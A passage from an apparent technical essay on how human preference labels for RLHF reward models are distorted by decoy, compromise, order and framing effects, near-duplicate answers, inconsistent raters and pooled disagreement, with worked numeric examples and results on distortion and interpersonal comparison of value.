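Unequal averages provably don't solve the problem, because with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any set of pairwise probabilities that the model can produce. Choices of the best of three options determine the averages and correlations, apart from the scale's zero and unit. The number of observations the proposed method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. It also grows with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is the probability of the least likely ordering of any three options, so the theorem is a poor guide to how many labels a real project would need.

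### When a worse option helps a better one

The bus example breaks IIA but satisfies a weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose an existing one. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) showed that people violate even this. Huber, Payne and Puto asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers and four other kinds of product, each described by two attributes. Some menus held only a target and a competitor. Others added a decoy that was worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. Suppose one beer is 80 cents cheaper and the other scores 20 points higher on quality. A decoy that has the same price as the cheaper beer but scores 10 points below it on quality makes the cheaper beer look good, although hardly anyone would choose the decoy.

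Adding a decoy that favours one option can increase the share of people who choose that option, which is known as the attraction effect. In one pair of cars, 44% of students chose Car A when there was no decoy, and 66% of another group chose it when a decoy favoured it. The effect was much smaller when 93 students repeated the task two weeks later without decoys: the favoured option's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier choices.

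Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that people also tend to choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one on the menu, which is called the compromise effect. In a later test with cameras, people split evenly between a $170 model and a $240 model. When the menu also included a $470 model, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the $170 one. Simonson suggests that people who don't know how to weigh the attributes look for a choice they can justify. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others, as labellers might if a supervisor reviews their work.

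Researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside such experiments. Critics argued in 2014 that it appears when numbers describe the attributes, but typically not when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room from a photo. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that the effect will disappear when other considerations matter more or people don't notice that the decoy is worse, and that it is often found when price is an attribute. According to Rath and colleagues, Trendl and colleagues found no effect with films in 2021, but the decoys may not have been truly worse than the targets. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) object that experiments had shown the effect only among people who were nearly indifferent, where it matters least. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) cites robust evidence of the opposite effect, in which a decoy drives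 people away from the option it resembles. It also cites evidence that menu effects weaken in larger menus. Large attraction effects seem unlikely among answers from a language model, which are more like films than like tables of prices and quality scores.

Pairwise comparisons couldn't reveal these effects even if they were large. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural model of choice, splits an option's score into its own value, an adjustment for each other option on the menu, an adjustment for each pair of other options, and so on. The compromise effect is an adjustment for a pair of other options, so it can't occur in a menu of two. Adjustments for a single other option can occur there, but comparisons can't separate them from the option's own value. If A scores 1 higher than B, A may be worth 1 more, or the two may be worth the same and A may gain 1 from being shown with B.

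Menu dependence can also be sensible. Huber and colleagues cite a 1974 paper by Corbin and Marley that describes a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Suppose this diner otherwise likes expensive food, and so would choose the second most expensive dish from a full menu. If offered only two dishes at a time, the diner would always choose the cheaper one. A reward model trained on these comparisons would rank the cheapest dish first.

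### Breaking a menu into pairs

Some developers show people several answers at once to get more information from each prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) warned early on, in *RLHF and IIA*, that this can make a reward model less accurate. They used GPT-4 to simulate labellers choosing among answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The simulated labellers chose GPT-4's informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time, and a reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer about as often. When each set contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, because the three similar answers split the votes for their style.

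A smaller example from the same paper shows how this happens. Suppose 60% of people prefer one style and 40% another, nobody cares about differences within a style, and every menu has two answers in the majority style and one in the minority style. The two majority answers each get 30% of the choices, and the minority answer gets 40%. A model that assumes IIA has to give the minority answer the highest score.

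Xu and colleagues suggested that turning such choices into pairs might fix the problem, but they didn't test this. In this example, turning the choice into pairs works only if people rank all three answers.

| What people report | How the developer fits it | Minority answer's lead over each majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | Directly, assuming IIA | 0.29 |
| Best of three | Broken into pairs | 0.29 |
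| Full ranking | Directly, assuming IIA | −0.69 |
| Full ranking | Broken into pairs | −0.41 |
| Separate comparisons | Bradley–Terry | −0.41 |

When people report only the best of three answers, each choice is recorded as a win over both of the others. If a minority answer wins 40 of 100 menus and two majority answers win 30 each, the minority answer beats each majority answer 40 times and loses to it 30 times. The remaining 30 menus, won by the other majority answer, don't show which of the two people preferred. A full ranking supplies those missing comparisons, so each pair splits 60 to 40 in favor of the majority answer, as it should.

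The direct method for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer, each obeying IIA. In the example, it gets the order right but exaggerates the gap. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that breaking a ranking into pairs discards its joint structure. In this case, that would hide the tendency of people who put one majority answer first to put the other second. Such patterns help distinguish similar options, like two buses, from dissimilar ones, like a bus and a car.

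Pairs taken from a ranking can't form a cycle, even if the person's separate choices would. And if a decoy or an option's middle position changed the ranking, the change may affect every pair taken from that ranking.

### Near-copies in the dataset

Similar answers can distort the scores even when each question offers only two answers. In Xing's example, with equal numbers of labels on each pair, B ranked above A because it won 64% of its comparisons and A won 60%. If we add a near-copy of B that labellers can't tell from the original, A still wins 60%, but B wins 40% against A, 50% against its copy and 88% against C, an average of 59%. A now ranks first, although labellers' choices between the original answers haven't changed.

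*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies this problem. A developer can merge exact duplicates before training, but language models rarely produce the same answer twice, and merging doesn't work for near-copies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy that reweights the loss so that near-copies count as versions of one answer. It works if similar answers have similar choice probabilities. Giving B and its copy half the usual weight each would return B to first place.

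Some training methods are even more sensitive. Xu and colleagues analyse one meant to express each idea as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that can be phrased in ten ways, and 40% prefer one that can be phrased in 100 ways. The method makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. But because the second idea has ten times as many phrasings, the first appears only 13% of the time (15/115).

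*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. With two options, RLHF almost always produced the one the majority preferred, but adding a third made it produce the other of the original two. The mixture that Nash learning looks for kept the majority's choice in both cases, though this isn't guaranteed when preferences form a cycle.

### Changing the question

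Labellers can also choose differently between the same two options when the question changes, most simply when the order of the options changes. Suppose A and B are equally good, but labellers favour whichever they read first by 1 on the logistic scale. If A always comes first, it wins 73% of the time and a reward model gives it a lead of 1. Randomising the order brings A back to 50%, but it also shrinks real leads. If A is better by 1, it wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to 69% and gives a fitted lead of 0.8. A developer who records the order can estimate the bias and correct the fitted lead.

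Asking for a price instead of a choice can reverse a preference. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. One explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by using real money, but it persisted.

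This complicates the use of payments to measure strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers first picked the better answer and then put a price on the improvement, so the price couldn't reverse the choice. But asking for a price could make some kinds of improvement look larger than others.

Which option people value more can also depend on whether they judge the options together or one at a time. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. People who saw only one offered $24 for the first or $20 for the second. It is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, but anyone can see that a cover is torn.

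Labellers usually compare two answers, while users see only one. A reward model trained on labellers' choices may therefore score a more complete answer higher than a tidier one, even if users who saw each answer alone would prefer the tidier one. That could be an improvement, since completeness probably matters more than tidiness. But comparing answers side by side can also draw labellers' attention to differences that no user would notice or care about.

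### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They describe several ways a label can fail to reflect a preference. A person may have no opinion and answer only because the task demands it. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. A person may also build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. Labellers may also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

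To see how common such problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a much larger set of pairs, but that set probably includes pairs in which the answers being rated were different, because the rate is about the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones.

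In 44 cases, a PRISM participant gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these to a lack of any opinion, 14 to preferences built on the spot, four to confusion or carelessness, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or as evasive. These classifications rest on the researchers' reading of the content. Participants also rated answers from several models side by side, so some of the changes may be menu effects, in which an answer's score depends on the other answers shown. A plain greeting, for example, might deserve a higher score next to a bad reply than next to a better one.

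The other dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of these prompts to be equivalent. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are very few, though, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

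The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix doesn't support that figure. There, the researchers repeatedly sampled five raters per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

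Even the 11.3% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts, where a small change in the raters can tip the majority. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It divides the variation in a person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in their ratings of randomly chosen prompts. Someone who gives mild prompts a low score and serious ones a high score, whatever the theme, would look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and they interpret this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. It could also mean that people who judge by topic score better on the measure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

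### Whether the average is stable

Arguably, none of this matters much if the average is stable. Someone who sees the answer about Kanye as balanced half the time and evasive half the time gives unpredictable ratings, but those ratings average 70.5 over many occasions. The Bradley–Terry model requires only stable choice probabilities, and more elaborate versions can allow for differences between labellers and questions. The repeated kidney questions showed that even difficult moral choices can be fairly stable when the question stays the same.

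But the average may depend on how the question is worded. If one wording makes the person see the answer as balanced 80% of the time, their average rating is about 80. If another makes them see it as evasive 80% of the time, the average is about 61. Collecting more labels under either wording would only give a more precise estimate of the average for that wording. A developer could average over both wordings, but would have to decide how much weight each should get, which the labels can't determine.

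The reply therefore works well against random changes of mind but less well against effects that push everyone in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone with no stable opinion on one question may have one on another, so researchers have to measure the problem separately for different kinds of content.

### What repeated and varied questions can reveal

Comparisons can expose many of these effects if the developer varies the question deliberately.

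| Possible effect | What would reveal it | What an unchanging procedure records |
|---|---|---|
| No settled opinion | The same pair again, much later | A close pair, or a preference if people have a habit when unsure |
| Order | The same pair with the answers swapped | A lead for whichever answer usually comes first |
| Wording | Two wordings, assigned at random | The preference under one wording |
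| Other options | The same pair with a third answer added | The preference in a menu of two |
| Side-by-side viewing | Separate groups who each judge one answer | The side-by-side preference |

Some of these checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each labeller's questions, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Checking for menu effects may cost much more. A developer would need about 80 people for each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 44% to 66%, as with Car A, and more than 4,000 for each menu to have the same chance of detecting a change from 53% to 56%.

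If the procedure for collecting choices never varies, more labels and new test comparisons won't reveal how it affects those choices. If people tended to choose the first answer, or whichever looked best side by side, a model that learned this tendency would predict the test labels better and so look more accurate.

Two labellers may agree completely about what a dying patient needs and still choose different replies because they understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive, the first will always choose the reply with survival figures and the second will always choose the comforting one. Repeating the question won't show this, because two people with different values would produce the same labels. To find out, researchers have to ask the labellers how they understood the instructions, or replace "helpful" with separate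 questions about information and support.

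## What pooled choices reveal about a group of people

Most reward datasets pool labels from many people without recording who gave which label. If 60% of the labels on a pair favour answer A, everyone may lean slightly towards A, or 60% of people may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B.

Asking people the same question twice distinguishes a group in which everyone leans slightly the same way from one that is firmly divided. Saravanan and colleagues show that it also measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. With a 60% share, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) in either group. One person asked twice also gives different answers 48% of the time if everyone leans slightly, but never does if people are firmly divided. The gap between the two rates measures the lasting disagreement, which is 0 percentage points in the first group and 48 in the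 second. People who remember their earlier answer may simply repeat it, which would make more of the disagreement look lasting than really is.

### Six rankings and three shares

Even without noise, pooled pairwise choices can fail to reveal what share of a group holds each ranking. Suppose everyone ranks answers a, b and c consistently and never makes an error. There are six possible rankings, and because their shares add up to 100%, describing the group takes five numbers. The comparisons supply only three, one for each pair. With ten answers, there are more than 3.6 million rankings and only 45 pairs.

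These two groups would produce the same comparisons.

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | Result on every pair | People whose favourite is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | a, b, c | c, b, a | 50–50 | 50% |
| Group 2 | b, a, c | c, a, b | 50–50 | None |

In Group 1, half the people rank a first and the other half rank it last. In Group 2, everyone ranks a second. A developer looking for a compromise should choose b for Group 1 and a for Group 2, but can't tell from the comparisons which group supplied them.

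Less even shares narrow the possibilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer a to b, 80% prefer a to c, and 60% prefer b to c. The share whose favourite is a could then be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The upper limit is 70% because only that many prefer a to b. At least 50% must have a as their favourite, since the 30% who prefer b to a and the 20% who prefer c to a make up at most half the group.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges like this to train a system. Ideally, the system would give each answer in proportion to the share of people whose favourite it is, a rule that voting theorists call random dictatorship. No method based on pairwise shares can follow this rule exactly, because groups with the same pairwise shares can have different favourites. The paper's method therefore works from the set of favourite shares that fit the comparisons. By contrast, without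 a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF and Nash learning would both give everyone the answer that 51% prefer.

Full rankings would remove the ambiguity, but so would also asking people to choose the best of all three answers. Their choices show how many people have each answer as their favourite. Everyone who prefers a to b either has a as their favourite or ranks the answers c, a, b. Subtracting the share whose favourite is a from the share who prefer a to b therefore gives the share who rank them c, a, b. We can find the shares for the other five rankings in the same way. This method assumes that seeing three answers at once doesn't change anyone's preferences. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also needed best-of-three choices to learn which values rise and fall together.

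Linking two answers from the same person also distinguishes the two groups. Everyone who picks a over b also picks a over c in Group 1, but picks c over a in Group 2. An anonymous identifier for each labeller is enough to show this difference if some people judge both pairs.

### Majorities and averages

Rankings leave out how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a health chatbot drops a warning from its answers. This is worth 1 to the 60% of people who find the warning tedious, and it costs the other 40%, who need it, 10 each. The change wins a vote by 60 to 40, but it lowers the average by 3.4:

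0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

Noise in people's choices may help here. If these values are on the logistic scale and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, people who gain 1 choose the change 73% of the time, and people who lose 10 almost never do. The change gets only 44% of the labels, so it loses. But the logistic curve is nearly flat at such large differences, so cutting the loss from 10 to 5 would raise the average from −3.4 to −1.4 but the share of labels only from 43.9% to 44.1%.

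When every pair of answers is sampled equally often, a reward model fitted to the choices ranks answers by their average win rate, known as the Borda count. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common kinds of people.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
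|---|---|---|---|
| People who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| People in a hurry | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| People who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. The reward model ranks it first, although it has the lowest average value and nobody likes it much.

Average win rates can also favor an attribute that most people oppose. Political scientists often run conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned attributes. They then report how much, on average, each attribute changes a candidate's chance of being chosen. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, 2022) proves that this average can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, even if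 every participant is rational and the estimates are unbiased.

For example, suppose the candidates differ only in gender and in their policy on one issue. 60% of voters put policy first and prefer men when the policies are the same. The other 40% put gender first and prefer women. Being a woman lowers a candidate's chance with the 60% by 25 percentage points, because gender matters to them only when the policies match, which happens half the time. It raises her chance with the 40% by 50 points. The average effect is a gain of 5 points (0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25), although most voters prefer a man to a woman with the same policy. If each voter prefers the same gender whatever the policies are, an average gain of 5 points means that between 40% and 73% of voters could prefer women. Abramson and colleagues propose reporting bounds of this kind. Defenders of the method reply that the average measures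 the change in a candidate's expected share of the vote, which election researchers often want to know. Both sides can be right, because the average can measure that change without showing which gender most voters prefer.

A developer who wants to follow majorities can collect several labels on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If every pair is equally common, the reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by a majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend this because an answer that beats every other by a majority will always come first. They also argue that it helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since most pairs have only one label and ordinary training therefore already follows the majority of recorded labels. But when people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a single label will favour the less popular answer 40%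 of the time, so the guarantee applies to the recorded labels and not to the population behind them.

### Losing a preference that everyone shares

A pooled score respects unanimous preferences if each answer can have any score and every pair is equally common. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that it may not if the score has to be a weighted sum of features. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of others.

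Suppose people compare three answers that differ only in length and warmth. For 60% of the people, an answer's value is its length plus twice its warmth. For the other 40%, it is the answer's warmth minus twice its length.

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody makes errors, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with 60% of the labels. In the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score, length has a weight of about 0.27 and warmth has a weight of zero. Suppose someone rewrites an answer to be half a unit shorter and one unit warmer. The new version is worth 1.5 more to 60% of the people and 2 more to the other 40%, but it gets a lower score than the original.

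More varied comparisons would probably correct this particular error. But Ge and colleagues show that such reversals can happen even when the data include the pair on which everyone agrees, because a single set of weights must also fit all the other pairs. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, later work extended the result to richer families of scores.

### Why anonymous labels don't fix the average

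The flatness of the logistic curve creates a problem that more data cannot solve. Three groups compare an answer with a proposed replacement, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Group | Labels for the replacement | Average gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 10% gain 10, 90% lose 0.22 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 10% lose 10, 90% gain 0.22 | 50% | −0.8 |

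The replacement is neutral, good or bad on average, but the labels are the same.

In their work on hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an early version of this result for two options and two kinds of people who never make errors. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* extended it to Bradley–Terry choices. Shirali and colleagues then proved it for any continuous link function. With at least two options and two kinds of people, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about the annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes one exception, a straight-line link function. Each extra unit of value would then add the same amount to the choice probability, so averaging the probabilities would also average the values.

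*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that one comparison per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average value. The theorem assumes that each person's value is a weighted sum of known features, that everyone's weights have the same overall size (their squares add up to 1), and that the questions vary the features in every possible direction. Because the overall size is fixed, someone who hardly cares about warnings must care more about something else, and questions about other features will reveal it. The assumption about weights supplies a common scale that the labels lack, so the theorem does not contradict the point above.

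Even with that scale, one comparison per person doesn't show how unequally an answer benefits people. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first. Two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of weights, and therefore how much an answer's value varies between people.

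### How much value the labels can lose

A method that can't find the best average may still come close. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang work out how close. Their measure is distortion, here the highest average value that any policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average. In their model, everyone values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses a over b with probability σ(β × difference in value). The number β measures how consistently people choose, and is the same for everyone. If each person labels one pair, and there may be many answers, no method can guarantee a ratio below

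(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited labels. RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model never does worse than the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The bound rises with β because more consistent choices contain less information about how strong people's preferences are. For example, suppose β is 5 and 19.9% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, even though the average value of a is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08. A method given only these even splits can do no better than guess which answer is a. With a thousand answers, it will almost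 always guess wrong and achieve only 40% of the possible value.

Nash learning attains the best possible guarantee, and the proof is short. For someone who values two answers at u and v,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv)

where L is 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and ℓ is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1. Averaging over people turns the left side into a win rate minus one half, and the right side into a formula that contains only average values. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. The left side is therefore at least zero when we compare those two, which gives

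L × (average value of the Nash policy) ≥ ℓ × (highest average value)

The ratio is therefore at most L/ℓ, the best possible guarantee. The proof for RLHF has to apply the inequality twice, which is why the number is squared. RLHF chooses the answer that does best against the opponents in the dataset, so the proof uses the inequality once to relate the chosen answer to those opponents and once to relate the opponents to the best answer.

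RLHF and Nash learning differ more when training has to stay close to the original model. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer c that the model almost never writes. The scores of answers a and b then depend mainly on how each does against c, although the trained system will mostly choose between a and b. In one such example, RLHF's ratio grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds. The example relies on a large mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model writes, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how badly RLHF can do without one. These results are all worst cases and don't measure how much value a typical reward model loses.

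### What it helps to know about the labellers

If a developer knows which kind of person gave each label, they can learn the average, at least under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people. One gains 3 from answer B instead of A, and the other loses 1, so the average gain is 1. If one person of each kind labels the pair, both choose B 25.6% of the time, and both choose A 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2. Dividing by the number of kinds gives 1, the average gain.

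Shirali and colleagues turn this into a training method that uses only the pairs on which all kinds of people agree. In the example, it would discard 71% of the data. They prove that with more than three kinds of people, any method that trains the policy directly on the labels must discard all the disagreements if it is to reach the right answer with unlimited data. Learning a separate reward model for each kind of person and averaging the scores keeps the disagreements but takes more computation to train.

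In a test on simulated people who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the ranking from the method's reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For language models trained without a separate reward model, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. Since the simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model, this shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. A less demanding option is to collect two labels from each person, which lets the developer estimate how much people differ and partly correct the scores.

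A system that knows something about its users can also give them different answers. If half the people value only A and half value only B, any single policy gives them an average value of 0.5, while giving each person their favourite raises it to 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to every group in a list at once, including groups that overlap, using one comparison per person. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the system is allowed to give them, the ratio for that group approaches 1. In an experiment that simulated choices from people's real ratings of four coffees, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the paper's method, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

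### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Every average in these results assumes that a unit of value means the same for everyone, and we can't confirm this from choices. If we multiply all of one person's values by ten and divide their β by ten, they choose exactly as before, but their values count ten times as much in the average. We couldn't detect the difference even if we knew who gave each label and had unlimited labels from each person.

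Giving everyone the same β assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences, so their choices get more weight. If two labellers cared equally about the answers but differed in attention by a factor of six, like the extremes in Xing's tilted-bar experiment, a developer who fitted each person's scores separately and averaged them would give the more attentive labeller six times the influence of the other.

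Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person is more satisfied than another, so anyone who compares them is making a value judgement. Kenneth Arrow built his theory of voting in 1951 without such comparisons. John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make them constantly by imagining themselves in someone else's position. He thought this was reasonable because people share the same basic psychology, though choices alone could not prove that they do.

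Amartya Sen defended a middle position in 1970, arguing that we may not know the exact exchange rate between two people's gains but can often rule out extreme ones. We don't need an exact rate to conclude that the burning of Rome harmed the Romans more than it pleased Nero. Dropping the health warning lowers the average unless a unit of value for the people who find it tedious is worth more than 6.7 units for the people who need it. A developer who is confident that the true rate is below 5 can keep the warning without knowing the rate more precisely. Sen's position seems the most useful one for reward learning, because developers can use it to identify which decisions depend on how they compare people's gains.

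Some aims require a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose answer A is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and answer B is worth 2 to each. A rule that helps whoever is worst off selects B. Adding 5 to both of Ben's values changes none of his choices, but it makes Ann the worst off under either answer, so the rule now selects A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only averages, possibly with unequal weights, don't depend on where each person's zero is set. This is a good reason to doubt that choices alone can support a rule about the worst off, but it doesn't show that such a rule is the wrong aim.

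One can also choose an exchange rate for fairness, for instance by giving everyone's values the same range, much as Whitfill and Slocum rescaled their labellers' payments. If the only two options are to keep the health warning or drop it, giving everyone a range of 1 leaves the gains at 1 and shrinks the losses from 10 to 1. Dropping the warning then raises the average by 0.2, so the average agrees with the majority vote.
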